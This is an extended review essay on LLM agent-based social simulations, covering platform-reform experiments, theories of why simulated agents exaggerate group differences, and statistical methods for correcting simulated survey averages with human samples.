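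Design choices can also change the main result. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) rebuilt a published simulation of echo chambers, in which people mostly hear views like their own. The effect reappeared, but a simpler agent design weakened it. With that design, the final polarisation score was 2.641 or 2.391, and the correlation between neighbours was 0.193 or 0.120, depending on whether agents were told their own current state.

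*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a way to study such choices. It sets up 100 agents whose opinions on AI regulation never change, then varies the size of their feeds, their memory, how often they are active and the network they start with. Any difference in the outcome must come from who sees and answers whom. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) adds the persona's format to the list of things to vary.

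### Testing reforms on simulated platforms

Simulated platforms let researchers test changes that social media companies are unlikely to let them try on real users. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a platform with 500 agents based on respondents to the American National Election Studies. Over 10,000 steps, agents could write about a news item, repost something or follow somebody. Half of each agent's feed came from accounts it followed, and half was popular posts from other accounts.

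Without any reform, about 8 per cent of links crossed party lines (an E–I index of −0.84). Attention was very unequal. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 if everybody gets the same to 1 if one person or post gets everything, was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11).

The researchers then tested six reforms:

- **Chronological posts** in the half of the feed from strangers cut the Gini coefficient to 0.51 for followers and 0.73 for reposts, but strengthened the link between partisanship and influence.
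- **Promoting posts rated high for empathy and reasoning** raised cross-party links to about 13 per cent and weakened that link, but made attention more unequal.
- **Showing fewer of the most reposted posts** made attention somewhat more equal.
- **Showing more posts from the other party, hiding follower and repost counts, or hiding bios** made little difference to any of the three problems.

Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the problems may arise from the basic cycle of posting, reposting and following rather than from recommendation algorithms. All of these results are internal to the model, since they compare one version of the simulation with another. The researchers present them as a starting point for further work.

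The simulation supports their explanation better for party separation than for inequality. Its ordinary feed already favoured popular posts, which is a simple recommendation algorithm, and inequality fell sharply when they removed that preference. Chance would also produce some inequality, since purely random reposting with an average of 1.1 reposts per post would give a Gini coefficient of about 0.5.

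The party separation may also have come from the personas, which listed the groups each agent loved and hated. When the Amsterdam team removed partisan statements from personas on the same platform, cross-party links approached the level of real political networks. The reforms may have failed because changing the feed doesn't change the hatreds written into the personas. If so, the simulation's results reflect the prompt more than they reflect social media.

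Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, checked one of their results against people. They used OASIS to show 13,835 GPT-4o mini agents 20 feeds of 40 real tweets each, and tested ways of getting the agents to engage with reliable news.

| Change to the feed | News actions per feed | News as a share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
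| None | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 0.227 | 7.6% |
| Two added, shown as posted by celebrities | 0.347 | 15.0% |
| Four news posts added | 0.363 | 12.0% |
| Two added, placed at or near the top | 1.618 | 40.8% |

Li and colleagues compared the agents with people in a field experiment that added news to YouTube recommendations. The share of news in what people watched rose by 1.36 points for every point added to the recommendations. The agents' share of news actions rose by 1.33 points per point with two added posts and by 1.11 with four.

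That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because all three results are fairly close to 1, the score anyone would get by picking posts at random. The share of news in their choices would then equal its share of the feed. The measures also differ, since the human study measured video watching while the simulation counted likes, comments, reposts and follows.

The largest effect, from moving news to the top of the feed, has no human data to compare it with and is probably largely due to how language models process text. Even in unmodified feeds, 70 per cent of the agents' actions involved the first three of the 40 posts. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but they scroll, whereas a model receives the whole feed as a single prompt and may give the beginning extra weight. Li and colleagues recommend separating a post's rank in the feed from its place in the prompt.

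The agents in this simulation also couldn't influence each other's feeds, because the program drew them at random at every step. When an agent shared a news post, the post didn't reach that agent's followers. The human check therefore tests how agents react to a feed, but not the feedback between users that makes a platform simulation different from a survey. Li and colleagues propose a stronger test, in which researchers first use the simulation to make predictions, then run the experiment on real users.

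## Theories of why agents exaggerate, and how far they have been tested

Researchers have looked for the causes of exaggeration in models' training, in prompts and in agents' memory. The best-tested result so far is that training a raw language model to be an assistant compresses its answers, making them less varied. Nobody has isolated a cause of exaggeration as clearly, though removing cues from prompts has shown which ones trigger it.

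| Proposed cause | Main prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping by representativeness | Real group differences become larger | Fits political questions, but no experiment on models has varied representativeness |
| Training towards typical answers | Compression | Experiments isolate the effect of post-training, but not of raters' taste for typical text |
| Training on one answer per context | Compression | Proof for an idealised case, plus one training experiment |
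| Persona label read as an instruction | Whatever the prompt mentions matters too much | Removing labels changes answers, but the reason is conjecture |
| Memory that favours dramatic events | Drama builds up over time | Conjecture |
| Safety training | Hostility is muted | Conjecture with indirect support |

### Stereotyping by representativeness

Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, modelled mathematically how people form exaggerated beliefs about groups. They assume that people give too much weight to whatever distinguishes a group from others, even if it is uncommon within the group. For example, only about 17 per cent of Florida's residents are over 65, but people think of Floridians as elderly because Florida differs most from the rest of the country in that age group.

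In one version of the model, the believed frequency of a trait t in group G is

p(t in G) × [p(t in G) / p(t elsewhere)]^θ,

divided by the sum of the same expression over all the possible traits, so that the beliefs add up to 100 per cent. The ratio in brackets is the trait's representativeness. θ sets how strongly it distorts beliefs, and at 0 they are accurate.

For example, 24 per cent of Americans in one political group and 13 per cent in another have "a great deal" of confidence in banks. With θ set to 1, "a great deal" gets a weight of 0.24 × 0.24/0.13 = 0.443 in the more confident group, and all other answers get 0.76 × 0.76/0.87 = 0.664. Dividing 0.443 by the total of 1.107 gives a believed share of 40 per cent. The same steps turn the other group's 13 per cent into 7 per cent, so the real gap of 11 points triples to about 33.

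The theory makes three testable predictions. First, stereotypes should contain a "kernel of truth", so if one group's answers tend to be higher, the believed gap should have the right direction. Second, there should be no distortion if two groups are identical, because every ratio is then 1. Third, beliefs about a group should depend on which group it is compared with. Bordalo and colleagues confirmed the third prediction in people by changing only the comparison group. They also found in political surveys that people exaggerated party differences more where representativeness was higher.

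Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, applied the theory to six language models. They asked each model where the Democratic and Republican parties stood on ten questions from the American National Election Studies, and compared the answers with where the parties' supporters placed themselves. They measured exaggeration with γ, defined by

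believed Republican mean = (1 + γ) × real Republican mean − γ × real Democratic mean.

On a health insurance scale where 7 means fully private, real Republicans averaged 4.9 and real Democrats 3.1. People asked to estimate these positions placed Republicans at 5.1 and Democrats at 2.9 on average, while GPT-3.5 placed them at 6.9 and 2.3. That makes γ about 0.1 for people and 1.1 for the model. Across the ten questions, γ averaged 0.44 for people and between 0.59 and 1.66 for the models. On a questionnaire about moral values, five of the six models had a lower average γ, and Llama 3 8B's was negative.

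These results fit the kernel-of-truth hypothesis, with two caveats. The averages depend heavily on questions where the parties hardly differ, because the real gap is the denominator of γ. A party's official position may also be more extreme than its supporters' views, so some answers counted as exaggeration could be correct answers to the question asked.

The study provides less evidence about representativeness itself. For Republicans, its second measure, ε, divides the same error as γ by a different positive number, so on any one question ε is positive whenever the model places Republicans too far to the right, whatever the reason. A better test would check whether models exaggerate most on the questions with the most representative answers, as Bordalo and colleagues did with people.

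Jeoung and colleagues also tried warning the models about the heuristic. On the election questions, five of the six models then scored lower on a measure of how far the most distinctive answer stood out. GPT-4's score fell from 115 to 27, compared with 18 in the survey data. But a warning about stereotypes might soften stereotyped answers whatever their cause.

*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the kernel-of-truth theory, which holds that agents exaggerate real group differences. The researchers showed people and two models ink blots and abstract art and asked what came to mind. Real Republicans and Democrats gave such similar answers that a classifier identified the party 49 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Other participants, told falsely that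 research had found party differences, then predicted what each side would see. The classifier identified the party in 65 per cent of their predictions and in 90 per cent of GPT-4o mini's. The model had produced a large group difference where there was almost none to exaggerate, and the content of that difference bore little relation to what people had seen.

However, when GPT-4o mini played a Republican or a Democrat, the classifier was right only 51 per cent of the time. Most generative agents work this way, so the invented stereotypes are more of a problem for researchers who ask a model to describe a group. (Personality was an exception. Answers written as an introvert or extrovert were easy to tell apart, at 77 per cent.)

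The theory could account for invented differences if the frequencies came from text rather than the population. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) lists a related explanation: people rarely state their demographic identity when they write, so a passage that mentions a group may well express an outsider's stereotype of it. A model could then reproduce its training text accurately and still caricature the group.

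Researchers could test this with models whose training data are public. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study that traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and men called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. None of the studies discussed here has traced a group stereotype in this way.

### Training towards typical answers

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue existing text, and rewards it for predicting how often each continuation occurs rather than for always giving the most common one. If 60 per cent of similar passages continue with "yes" and 40 per cent with "no", the model scores best by assigning those probabilities. Variety disappears only if the software then always picks the more likely word, or if the training text leaves out unusual views.

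Post-training, which turns the pretrained "base" model into an assistant, adds a stronger bias. In preference tuning, a common stage of post-training, people compare answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer more often. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "typicality bias" for raters' tendency to choose familiar-sounding text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that even among equally correct answers, raters tend to favour those a base model is more likely to give.

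This would cause compression because standard preference tuning multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. If the reward rises linearly with the logarithm of the original probability, tuning raises every probability to some power above 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1. With a power of 2, a 60–40 split becomes 69–31. With a very high power, nearly every agent gives the majority answer.

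In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) came closest to isolating the effect of post-training. They had models draw answers from simple distributions, such as a fair coin or a 70–30 split, and measured the share of draws that would have to change to match the target, so a perfect score is zero.

| Model | Average distance from target |
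|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base | 0.236 |
| OLMo 2, after fine-tuning on example answers | 0.321 |
| OLMo 2, after preference tuning as well | 0.411 |
| OLMo 2, after a final stage of reinforcement learning | 0.442 |
| Qwen2.5, base | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5, base plus more training without instructions | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 0.540 |

The Qwen comparison suggests that the kind of training matters, since trillions more words of ordinary training did no harm. Jang and colleagues then took the difference between Qwen's weights before and after instruction tuning and added varying amounts of it to the base model. The distance rose from 0.198 with none of the difference added to 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125 per cent. The prompt stayed the same throughout, so the change in weights caused the loss of variety.

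Typicality bias can't be the only reason. OLMo 2 got worse before its preference tuning began, and Mistral 7B, whose developer describes no such stage, also showed a large gap between its base and tuned versions (0.20 against 0.45). However, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes work in which fine-tuning on examples preserved variety and preference tuning reduced it. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, the stage at which most variety disappears differs between model families, and some models are too varied for the task.

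The same collapse appeared in simulated surveys. Jang and colleagues ran GPT-4o 50 times on each pair of persona and question, and for 57 per cent of the pairs it gave the same answer every time. Each persona consisted of six demographic facts and stood for thousands of people who disagree, so its answers should have varied, even though one real person might well be that consistent.

*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) shows how far such a collapse can distort a total. Agents built from Turkish survey respondents, with party preference left out, gave the largest party 88.0 per cent of the vote in a past election, when it actually received 42.6 per cent. In other scenarios, the agents' answers were most concentrated on one option where a single answer seemed correct. Raising the randomness setting didn't help, because it varies each agent's wording without making the agents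 differ from each other in the right ways.

### One recorded answer where people vary

Fine-tuning can cause compression even without raters. Wang, Chen and Wen (2026) note in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* that people might answer the same question differently on another day. A dataset records only one of those possible answers, and ordinary fine-tuning treats it as the correct one.

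They measure how much a person's answers could vary with the subjectivity coefficient. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁ to p_K, the coefficient is

κ = Σ pₖ log pₖ,

which is 0 when the person would always give the same answer and falls as the answers become more varied. The normalised version,

s = −κ / log K,

is easier to read. It runs from 0 for a fully predictable answer to 1 when every option is equally likely. Arithmetic has an s near 0. A question that someone would answer in three ways with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent has an s of 0.94.

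Training rewards a model for giving the recorded answer a high probability, so if each pairing of person and question occurs only once, the model scores best by giving that answer a probability of 100 per cent. In the example, even a model that picked the most common answer would misplace half of the probability. Wang and colleagues prove that this error has a lower bound that rises with s.

The proof assumes a model flexible enough to fit every training case separately, but a real model also generalises. If it can't distinguish between 100 similar people, 60 of whom said yes, its best prediction for each of them is a 60 per cent chance of yes. This may be why fine-tuning on single answers closed two thirds of the compression gap for Park's interview twins instead of making it worse.

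Wang and colleagues tested a remedy using data from 193 people, who each answered 100 questions by dividing "probability balls" among the options. Training used only one answer per person and question, which the remedy replaced with the mix of answers from similar cases. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this reduced the model's distance from people's full distributions by 31 per cent. The result is good evidence that single answers are a poor training target for a simulator. They may also explain the collapse in general-purpose assistants, which often learn from one model answer per instruction, but that is conjecture.

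### How compression can turn into exaggeration

A pull towards typical answers doesn't automatically widen the gap between groups. In the bank example, applying the power of 2 changes the two groups' figures from 24 and 13 per cent to 9 and 2 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 11 points to 7. If the model always gave the majority answer, both groups would be at zero and there would be no gap.

The result changes when the groups have different majority answers. Shares of 55 and 45 per cent become 60 and 40, which doubles the gap. Always picking the majority answer widens it further. Compression alone can therefore exaggerate some differences and flatten others, depending on whether the groups fall on the same side of 50 per cent.

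If every agent gives its group's likelier answer, this exaggerates a difference like the one over banks only when something else has first moved a group across that line. Representativeness could do that. With θ at 2, the believed shares are 59 and 3 per cent, so if every agent then gives its group's likelier answer, everyone in the first group has a great deal of confidence in banks and nobody in the second does. This combination would explain why one of Chen and colleagues' simulations divided so sharply by politics over banks. The explanation is only an inference from the arithmetic, since nobody has tested the two mechanisms together.

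The most relevant comparison is in *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026), which tested three base models and their post-trained versions. Each model answered 59 questions about the economy as Democrats, Republicans and members of four other groups. The models replied in free text, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's options. Differences between groups were about 70 per cent as large as the human differences in the base models, and about twice as large as the human differences in the post-trained ones. The base models also better reproduced which groups were close to each other.

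This suggests that post-training turns flattening into exaggeration, but two features of the study weaken the conclusion. It measured how little the groups' answers overlapped, so some of the doubling may be compression, as with the country-only prompts. The prompts also differed, with base models continuing an interview and post-trained models being told to simulate someone. An older comparison is weak evidence in the same direction. Jeoung and colleagues found that Llama 2's base and chat versions agreed on 40 per cent of 20 placements of the parties, and that the base version exaggerated less on another 30 per cent.

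Broader tests also favour base models as simulators. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found this effect in every model family it examined, and found it was larger in newer models. That may help explain why Chen's larger, more capable models stereotyped at least as much as a small one. *SimBench* (2025) found that base models were more accurate where people disagreed and instruction-tuned models were more accurate where people agreed, which is what compression would produce.

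*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) goes further. It attributes bias and lost diversity to post-training and claims that pretrained models have neither problem. This claim seems too strong, because the base models in Grief-Albert and colleagues' study flattened group differences, and Jang's base models failed on every five-option target that wasn't uniform.

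### The persona label as an instruction

Another explanation is that agents exaggerate their personas because post-training rewards models for acting on what the prompt contains. A persona prompt is odd because real survey respondents don't announce that they are strong Democrats before saying whether they trust banks. Somebody who writes this in a prompt presumably wants it to affect the answer.

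If so, models should give too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions, and removing it should reduce the exaggeration. The Amsterdam experiments fit this prediction, since deleting the lists of loved and hated groups brought party ratings closer together. But switching a Lithuanian employee's gender hardly changed the answers, and most of the models given the wrong person's profile produced differences that were much too small. A complete theory would have to specify which labels a model overuses.

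One possible explanation is that a persona moves the model's answer from its default towards a stereotype. Suppose the default is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, the stereotypes of two groups are 20 and 80, and the groups' real averages are 45 and 55. If the persona moves the answer a tenth of the way, the agents average 47 and 53, and the difference between the groups is too small. If it moves the answer halfway, they average 35 and 65, and the difference is three times the real one. The same model could therefore flatten one difference and exaggerate another. However, this explanation can fit almost any result unless researchers measure the default and the stereotype separately.

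There is some evidence that the movement can be towards stereotypes. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) cites a study in which models sometimes gave the position associated with a persona's demographic group instead of the one the persona was supposed to hold. *The Personality Trap* (2026) suggests, as an interpretation, that extreme personality traits push generated personas towards text where stereotypes are more prominent.

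The wording of the role may also matter. In Özkan's surveys, adding a backstory and an instruction to play the character lowered accuracy by 10 to 11 points out of 100 and reduced the spread of answers to between 0.20 and 0.37 of the human spread. In a flight-booking task, Özkan first told the model to give "THIS person's decision" and not its own view. The simulated travellers, most of them on modest incomes, then seemed indifferent to whether a flight was long enough to need a meal. With neutral wording and enough money in the budget, they bought meals far more often on long flights. Because Özkan changed the wording and the budget together, the experiment can't show how much the wording contributed.

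Grief-Albert and colleagues propose that a post-trained model always plays an assistant, and that the assistant then plays the survey respondent. People doing impressions tend to pick out the obvious features, so an assistant playing a Republican might do the same. The researchers say this is untested, and that post-training might make outputs less random without one role being played through another. Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by checking whether different personas pass through the same representation inside a model.

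### Memory for dramatic events

Stored memory can also make agents exaggerate. Software like the simulated town's favours memories rated as important, so a quarrel can keep returning to the prompt long after a quiet lunch has dropped out. Each retrieval also resets the memory's recency score, which makes the next retrieval more likely. If the model then writes reflections about the quarrel, these are stored as memories too.

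van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, include an exercise that changes this mechanism on purpose. Two baristas, Dolores and Maeve, have matching personalities and work for a moody manager called Bernard. Maeve has the standard memory. Dolores's memory adds a fourth term to the retrieval score, for emotional intensity, and multiplies it by 1.5 if the event was unpleasant.

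Suppose Bernard insults a barista and a customer praises her, and the two events are equally recent, relevant and important, with standard scores of 2.2 each. They tie in Maeve's memory. If both events have an emotional intensity of 0.8, the insult scores 3.4 in Dolores's memory and the praise scores 3.0, while an equally important neutral event stays at 2.2. The insult comes first whenever the program searches Dolores's memories of work, so it could affect her plans, conversations and later reflections.

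van Duijn and colleagues say the change has measurable effects on behaviour, but they print no figures and compare neither barista with people. Nor is it clear that Dolores is the less realistic of the two. People also remember insults better than compliments, which is why the authors added the bias. An agent exaggerates only if its memory favours bad events more than human memory does, and finding that out would require diaries or recall tests from people who had lived through similar events.

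Memory can't be the main cause of the distortions in surveys, because most survey agents answered each question from a fixed prompt and had no memory of earlier events. Memory might still increase distortion in long simulations, where each day's errors become part of the next day's prompt.

### Why hostility can be muted while partisanship grows

None of these theories easily explains why agents are too partisan and too polite at once. In the election study, most models used far too many hashtags when given only a user's political leaning, yet wrote few toxic replies. Rudeness is a noticeable feature of political argument online, so a general tendency to exaggerate should have increased it too.

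Safety training could explain why agents understate differences in hostility between groups but still exaggerate party slogans. It penalises abusive text whichever persona the agent is playing, while a party slogan is usually harmless. Suppose 20 per cent of one group's replies are hostile and 10 per cent of another's, and training cuts the odds of a hostile reply to a tenth. The shares fall to 2.4 and 1.1 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 1.3. The same training does not suppress slogans such as "Vote Republican!", so other mechanisms can still exaggerate them.

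*Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* argues that preference tuning rewards the behaviour people want from a model, which may differ from how people behave. It adds that survey answers in the training text may already be more socially acceptable than people's real views. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) describes a "Lake Wobegon Effect", in which every simulated person is better than the human average, and attributes it to training that fixes the model's identity as a helpful agent. It also reports that instruction-tuned models predict real Reddit conversations less well than base models of the same size. However, Reddit conversations differ from an assistant's in many ways besides hostility.

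Safety training seems to suppress hostility without removing the ability to produce it. In the election study, agents became more toxic once they received users' own tweets. The Kuaishou agents, however, stayed polite even with long histories. Neither study compared a model before and after safety training with the same users and prompts. Researchers could do this with models like OLMo, whose developers release a version from each training stage. If the explanation is right, hostile replies should become less common at the stage that penalises them, but hashtags and party slogans should not.

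## What simulations can be used as evidence for

Researchers can use agents without knowing why the agents exaggerate, as long as the exaggeration doesn't affect the conclusion. Agents that are too partisan can still help a survey designer find confusing questions, but they could mislead a campaign choosing which voters to approach. Researchers disagree about which uses are already safe and what evidence would show that the others are.

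### Cheap mistakes and missing validation

Anthis and colleagues argue that agents are already good enough for pilot studies, where researchers look for problems in a design, and for exploratory studies, where they look for ideas worth testing. If agents suggest a wrong hypothesis, the later study with people can expose it, so the mistake does little harm. They also expect agents to improve, because most studies have tried only a few of the available methods.

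Some critics think language models are too unlike people ever to stand in for them. Anthis and colleagues reply that this question must be settled by testing rather than theory. They want researchers to publish simulated predictions and expert forecasts before collecting human data. They also point out that the favourable study of 70 American experiments didn't report how well GPT-4 predicted the results that people found hard to guess, where a simulation would be most useful. Laypeople scored 0.84 on the measure where GPT-4 scored 0.91, so many of the results were fairly easy to guess.

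Larooij and Törnberg (2025) are more doubtful in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*. They reviewed simulations of interacting agents and found that researchers often judged them by whether the behaviour looked plausible, or by outcomes only loosely connected to the mechanism under study. Rule-based simulations had a similar problem for decades, which is one reason many social scientists ignored them.

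Language models make individual agents more lifelike but make simulations harder to validate. An agent's decisions are harder to trace when they come from a language model than when they follow written rules, and they can change from one run to the next. A pattern that seems to emerge from the agents' interactions may instead come from a published finding that the model has memorised. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these simulations have neither the simplicity of formal models nor the empirical support of data-driven ones.

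Both sides want more comparisons with people, but they disagree mainly about what to do until those exist. The argument that mistakes do little harm works for a questionnaire that people will answer next month, but not for a simulated society if nobody plans a human study that could expose the mistakes.

### Plausible characters and missing environments

*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) argues that convincing role-play doesn't show that an agent decides as a person would, because many different decision processes can produce equally plausible text. This matters most when researchers compare policies, because a small change in a persona's wording or the format of an agent's memory can shift the results, and researchers may mistake that shift for the effect of a policy.

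They also object that conversation is only part of social life. A platform that hides false posts changes what users see. A simulation in which agents only exchange messages can represent this policy only by telling the agents about it, which tests something else. Li and Tao want researchers to specify who sees what, in which order agents act and what their actions change. This would make artefacts easier to find, such as the shared list order that made agents agree so quickly in the naming game, but it wouldn't correct the agents' own errors.

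### Limiting the claim

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu et al.) proposes that researchers should claim only what their validation supports. If agents match people's average behaviour but vary too little, researchers can still report broad collective patterns, but should be cautious about exact proportions and individual decisions. If the average is wrong too, researchers may learn little about real people from the simulation.

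In one game, each player tries to guess two thirds of the average guess. Both GPT-4's and people's guesses clustered around 33, 50 and 66, but GPT-4 chose the numbers in between much less often. The simulation is therefore evidence of where people's guesses cluster, but not of how many people guess 40.

Nine of the 21 studies reviewed addressed questions whose answers depend heavily on differences between agents, such as when a group reaches a tipping point. Only four of the nine checked both the average and the variance.

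Checking both is a sensible minimum, but it isn't enough. Agents can match people on both and still have opinions that are too strongly correlated across questions. Broad group patterns can also be wrong, as in the public goods game, where most models' contributions rose while people's fell.

### Why one successful replication does not validate the next simulation

Researchers often show that agents reproduce some human results, then use the agents to answer related questions for which there is no human data. Jessica Hullman and colleagues argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that this kind of check can't rule out systematic errors. They draw on Ludwig and colleagues, who set out two conditions for using a model's answers in place of people's.

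One condition for using a simulation as evidence is that the model wasn't trained on the situations the researcher wants to study. Otherwise, its accuracy on familiar experiments will overstate its accuracy on new ones.

The model's errors must also not change the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. If agents playing Democrats give slightly too much to charity and agents playing Republicans slightly too little, the party difference will be wrong even if the overall average is right. Hullman and colleagues cite a test by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90 per cent accurate, yet a regression using them was off by roughly 30 per cent. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

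To confirm that a simulation's errors are harmless, researchers need human answers to the question they are studying. If they have enough of those answers, they have little reason to run the simulation.

Random sampling partly solves the problem of familiar experiments. A researcher can list every version of a game, with different numbers of players and different budgets, then test a random selection on people. The agents' accuracy on those versions is a fair estimate of their accuracy on the whole list, even if the model has memorised some of them. This estimate doesn't apply to games that aren't on the list.

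### What six uses require

| Use | What agents must get right | What would defeat it | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in a questionnaire | Some of the places where people go wrong | Agents understand questions that confuse people | Plant known faults and count how many the agents reveal |
| Generating hypotheses | Which ideas are more likely to be true | Agents respond to treatments that don't affect people | Test some rejected ideas on people as well, and compare success rates |
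| Ranking interventions | The order of the effects | Agents exaggerate some effects more than others | Test interventions from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking on people |
| Estimating a population average | The average, or an error that researchers can measure | Agents lean towards the model's default answer | Compare agents with a random sample of the people they represent |
| Comparing groups | The size and direction of the difference | Exaggeration or flattening | Collect enough human answers in every group |
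| Forecasting a policy's effect | How people respond, and how they then affect each other | Inflated treatment effects, unrealistic interaction or a missing part of the environment | Publish the forecast before a real trial |

Finding faults in a questionnaire is the safest use of simulations. The designer can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, and some faults, such as a link that skips a page, have little to do with human psychology. But agents often know more than the people they represent, so a question that agents understand may still confuse people.

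Using agents to generate hypotheses is riskier than the argument that mistakes do little harm implies. Suppose 10 of 100 possible treatments work. In Cui and colleagues' replications, models produced a significant effect about three quarters of the time, whether or not the original study had found one. At that rate, agents would pick about 8 treatments that work and 68 that don't. About one in ten of these would work, the same as if the researcher had picked at random. Selecting by effect size may work better than selecting by significance, and some of the original studies may have missed real effects. Still, a researcher should check that the agents' choices beat random ones.

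Simulations can be used to rank interventions even if the agents double every effect. The ranking fails if agents react especially strongly to something that has little influence on people. In the simulated news feeds, for instance, agents concentrated on the first few posts, so any intervention that moved news to the top would rank high.

Hullman and colleagues warn that simulated rankings are less precise than they look. In one set of simulations they describe, agents got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and the two failures were among the smaller effects. The order of effects ranked next to each other may therefore be meaningless. If laboratories published their simulated rankings alongside the later human results, others could learn how large a simulated difference must be for the order to be reliable.

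Group comparisons need their own human data, because a simulation with accurate totals can still be wrong about which group to target. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found this error in half or more of the cases with one model.

Forecasting a policy's effect is the hardest use, because errors in individual responses, interactions and the environment can all affect the result. Anthis and colleagues suggest validating parts of a large simulation with human studies when testing the whole is impossible. This would catch some errors, but agents that behave realistically when tested individually can still interact unrealistically. Checking forecasts against past policies is also an imperfect test, because the model's training data may include their results.

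### Correcting a simulated average

Statistical correction uses a small sample of people to measure how wrong the agents are, so the agents don't have to be accurate. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) treat people as the gold standard and agents' answers as additional information that may or may not help. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces the idea behind this method to survey methods from the 1980s and 1990s that combined a human sample with predictions from a statistical model.

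The researcher creates agents for a large number of people and gets real answers from a small random sample of the same population, whose members also have agents. The simplest correction is

corrected average = average of all agents + average of (human answer − agent's answer) in the sample.

Suppose a survey asks for a rating from 0 to 100, and the agents average 60. A sample of 100 people averages 50, while their own agents average 58. The agents in the sample are 8 points too high on average, so the corrected average is 60 − 8 = 52.

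The corrected figure is above 50 because the sampled people's agents gave lower ratings than agents in general. If the agents know something about individuals, this suggests that the sample happened to include people with slightly low ratings. How far the estimate should move depends on how much the agents know, so researchers add a weight, λ:

corrected average = human average + λ × (average of all agents − average of the sample's agents).

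A weight of 0 ignores the agents, and a weight of 1 gives the simple correction. When there are far more agents than people, the most precise estimate comes from

λ = r × (standard deviation of people's answers / standard deviation of agents' answers),

where r is the correlation between people's answers and those of their agents. The table continues the example, with a standard deviation of 30 for people and 20 for agents. It shows each estimate with its 95 per cent margin of error.

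| Method | If r = 0.20 | If r = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| People only (λ = 0) | 50.0 ± 5.9 | 50.0 ± 5.9 |
| Full weight (λ = 1) | 52.0 ± 6.4 | 52.0 ± 4.5 |
| Best weight | 50.6 ± 5.8 | 51.9 ± 4.5 |

If the agents are weak predictors, giving them full weight is worse than ignoring them. Full weight improves precision only when the agents' standard deviation is less than 2r times the human one, where r is the correlation between agent and human responses. If r is 0.20 and the human standard deviation is 30 points, the limit would be 12 points.

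With the best weight and unlimited agents, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − r² times its original value, as Chen, Guo and Li (2026) show in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. The effective sample size, meaning the number of people who would give an equally precise estimate without any agents, therefore grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − r²).

Peng's digital twins had an average correlation of 0.20, which gives a factor of 1.04, so 1,000 people with twins would give as precise an estimate as 1,042 people without them. Park's best prompted twins reached 0.64 on survey questions with ordered answers, which gives a factor of 1.69 and raises the equivalent sample to 1,694. If people's answers are linearly related to their agents' answers, no other unbiased method using the same predictions can give a more precise estimate in large samples.

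The 69 per cent gain is optimistic for two reasons. The formula needs an ordinary correlation, which would usually be lower than the type of correlation reported as 0.64. Park's twins also depend on interviews with real people, so their number is limited, and r² in the formula has to be multiplied by N / (n + N), where n people answer the new question themselves and N are represented only by their twins. If 200 of Park's 1,052 participants answered, the gain would be 50 per cent.

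Researchers can easily create any number of agents from demographics, but in Peng's study these agents' answers had an average correlation of 0.145 with those of the people they represented, so they explained only about 2 per cent of the variance in people's answers.

### Small gains in practice

Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. Hullman and colleagues report that this raised the effective sample size to 11,275 at most, a gain of about 13 per cent.

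Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested correction on a US survey of what people eat and on two Pew questions, about living standards and the Supreme Court. They used four language models, four ways of simulating the answers and 100 human responses per question. These are the average results across the three questions:

| Correction | Error, as a share of the true value | Change in effective sample compared with people only |
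|---|---|---|
| None | 35–86% | – |
| Full weight | 7–19% | −32% to −43% |
| Best weight | 3–5% | +1% to +7% |

The best single result was a 14 per cent gain on the diet survey, with personas based on each person's earlier answers. By the formula, this gain and the one for moral dilemmas both correspond to a correlation of about 0.35.

The fall in error from 86 per cent to 5 is due mostly to the 100 people's answers rather than to the simulation. If adding agents was like adding between one and seven more people, averaging the 100 human answers alone would have been almost as accurate.

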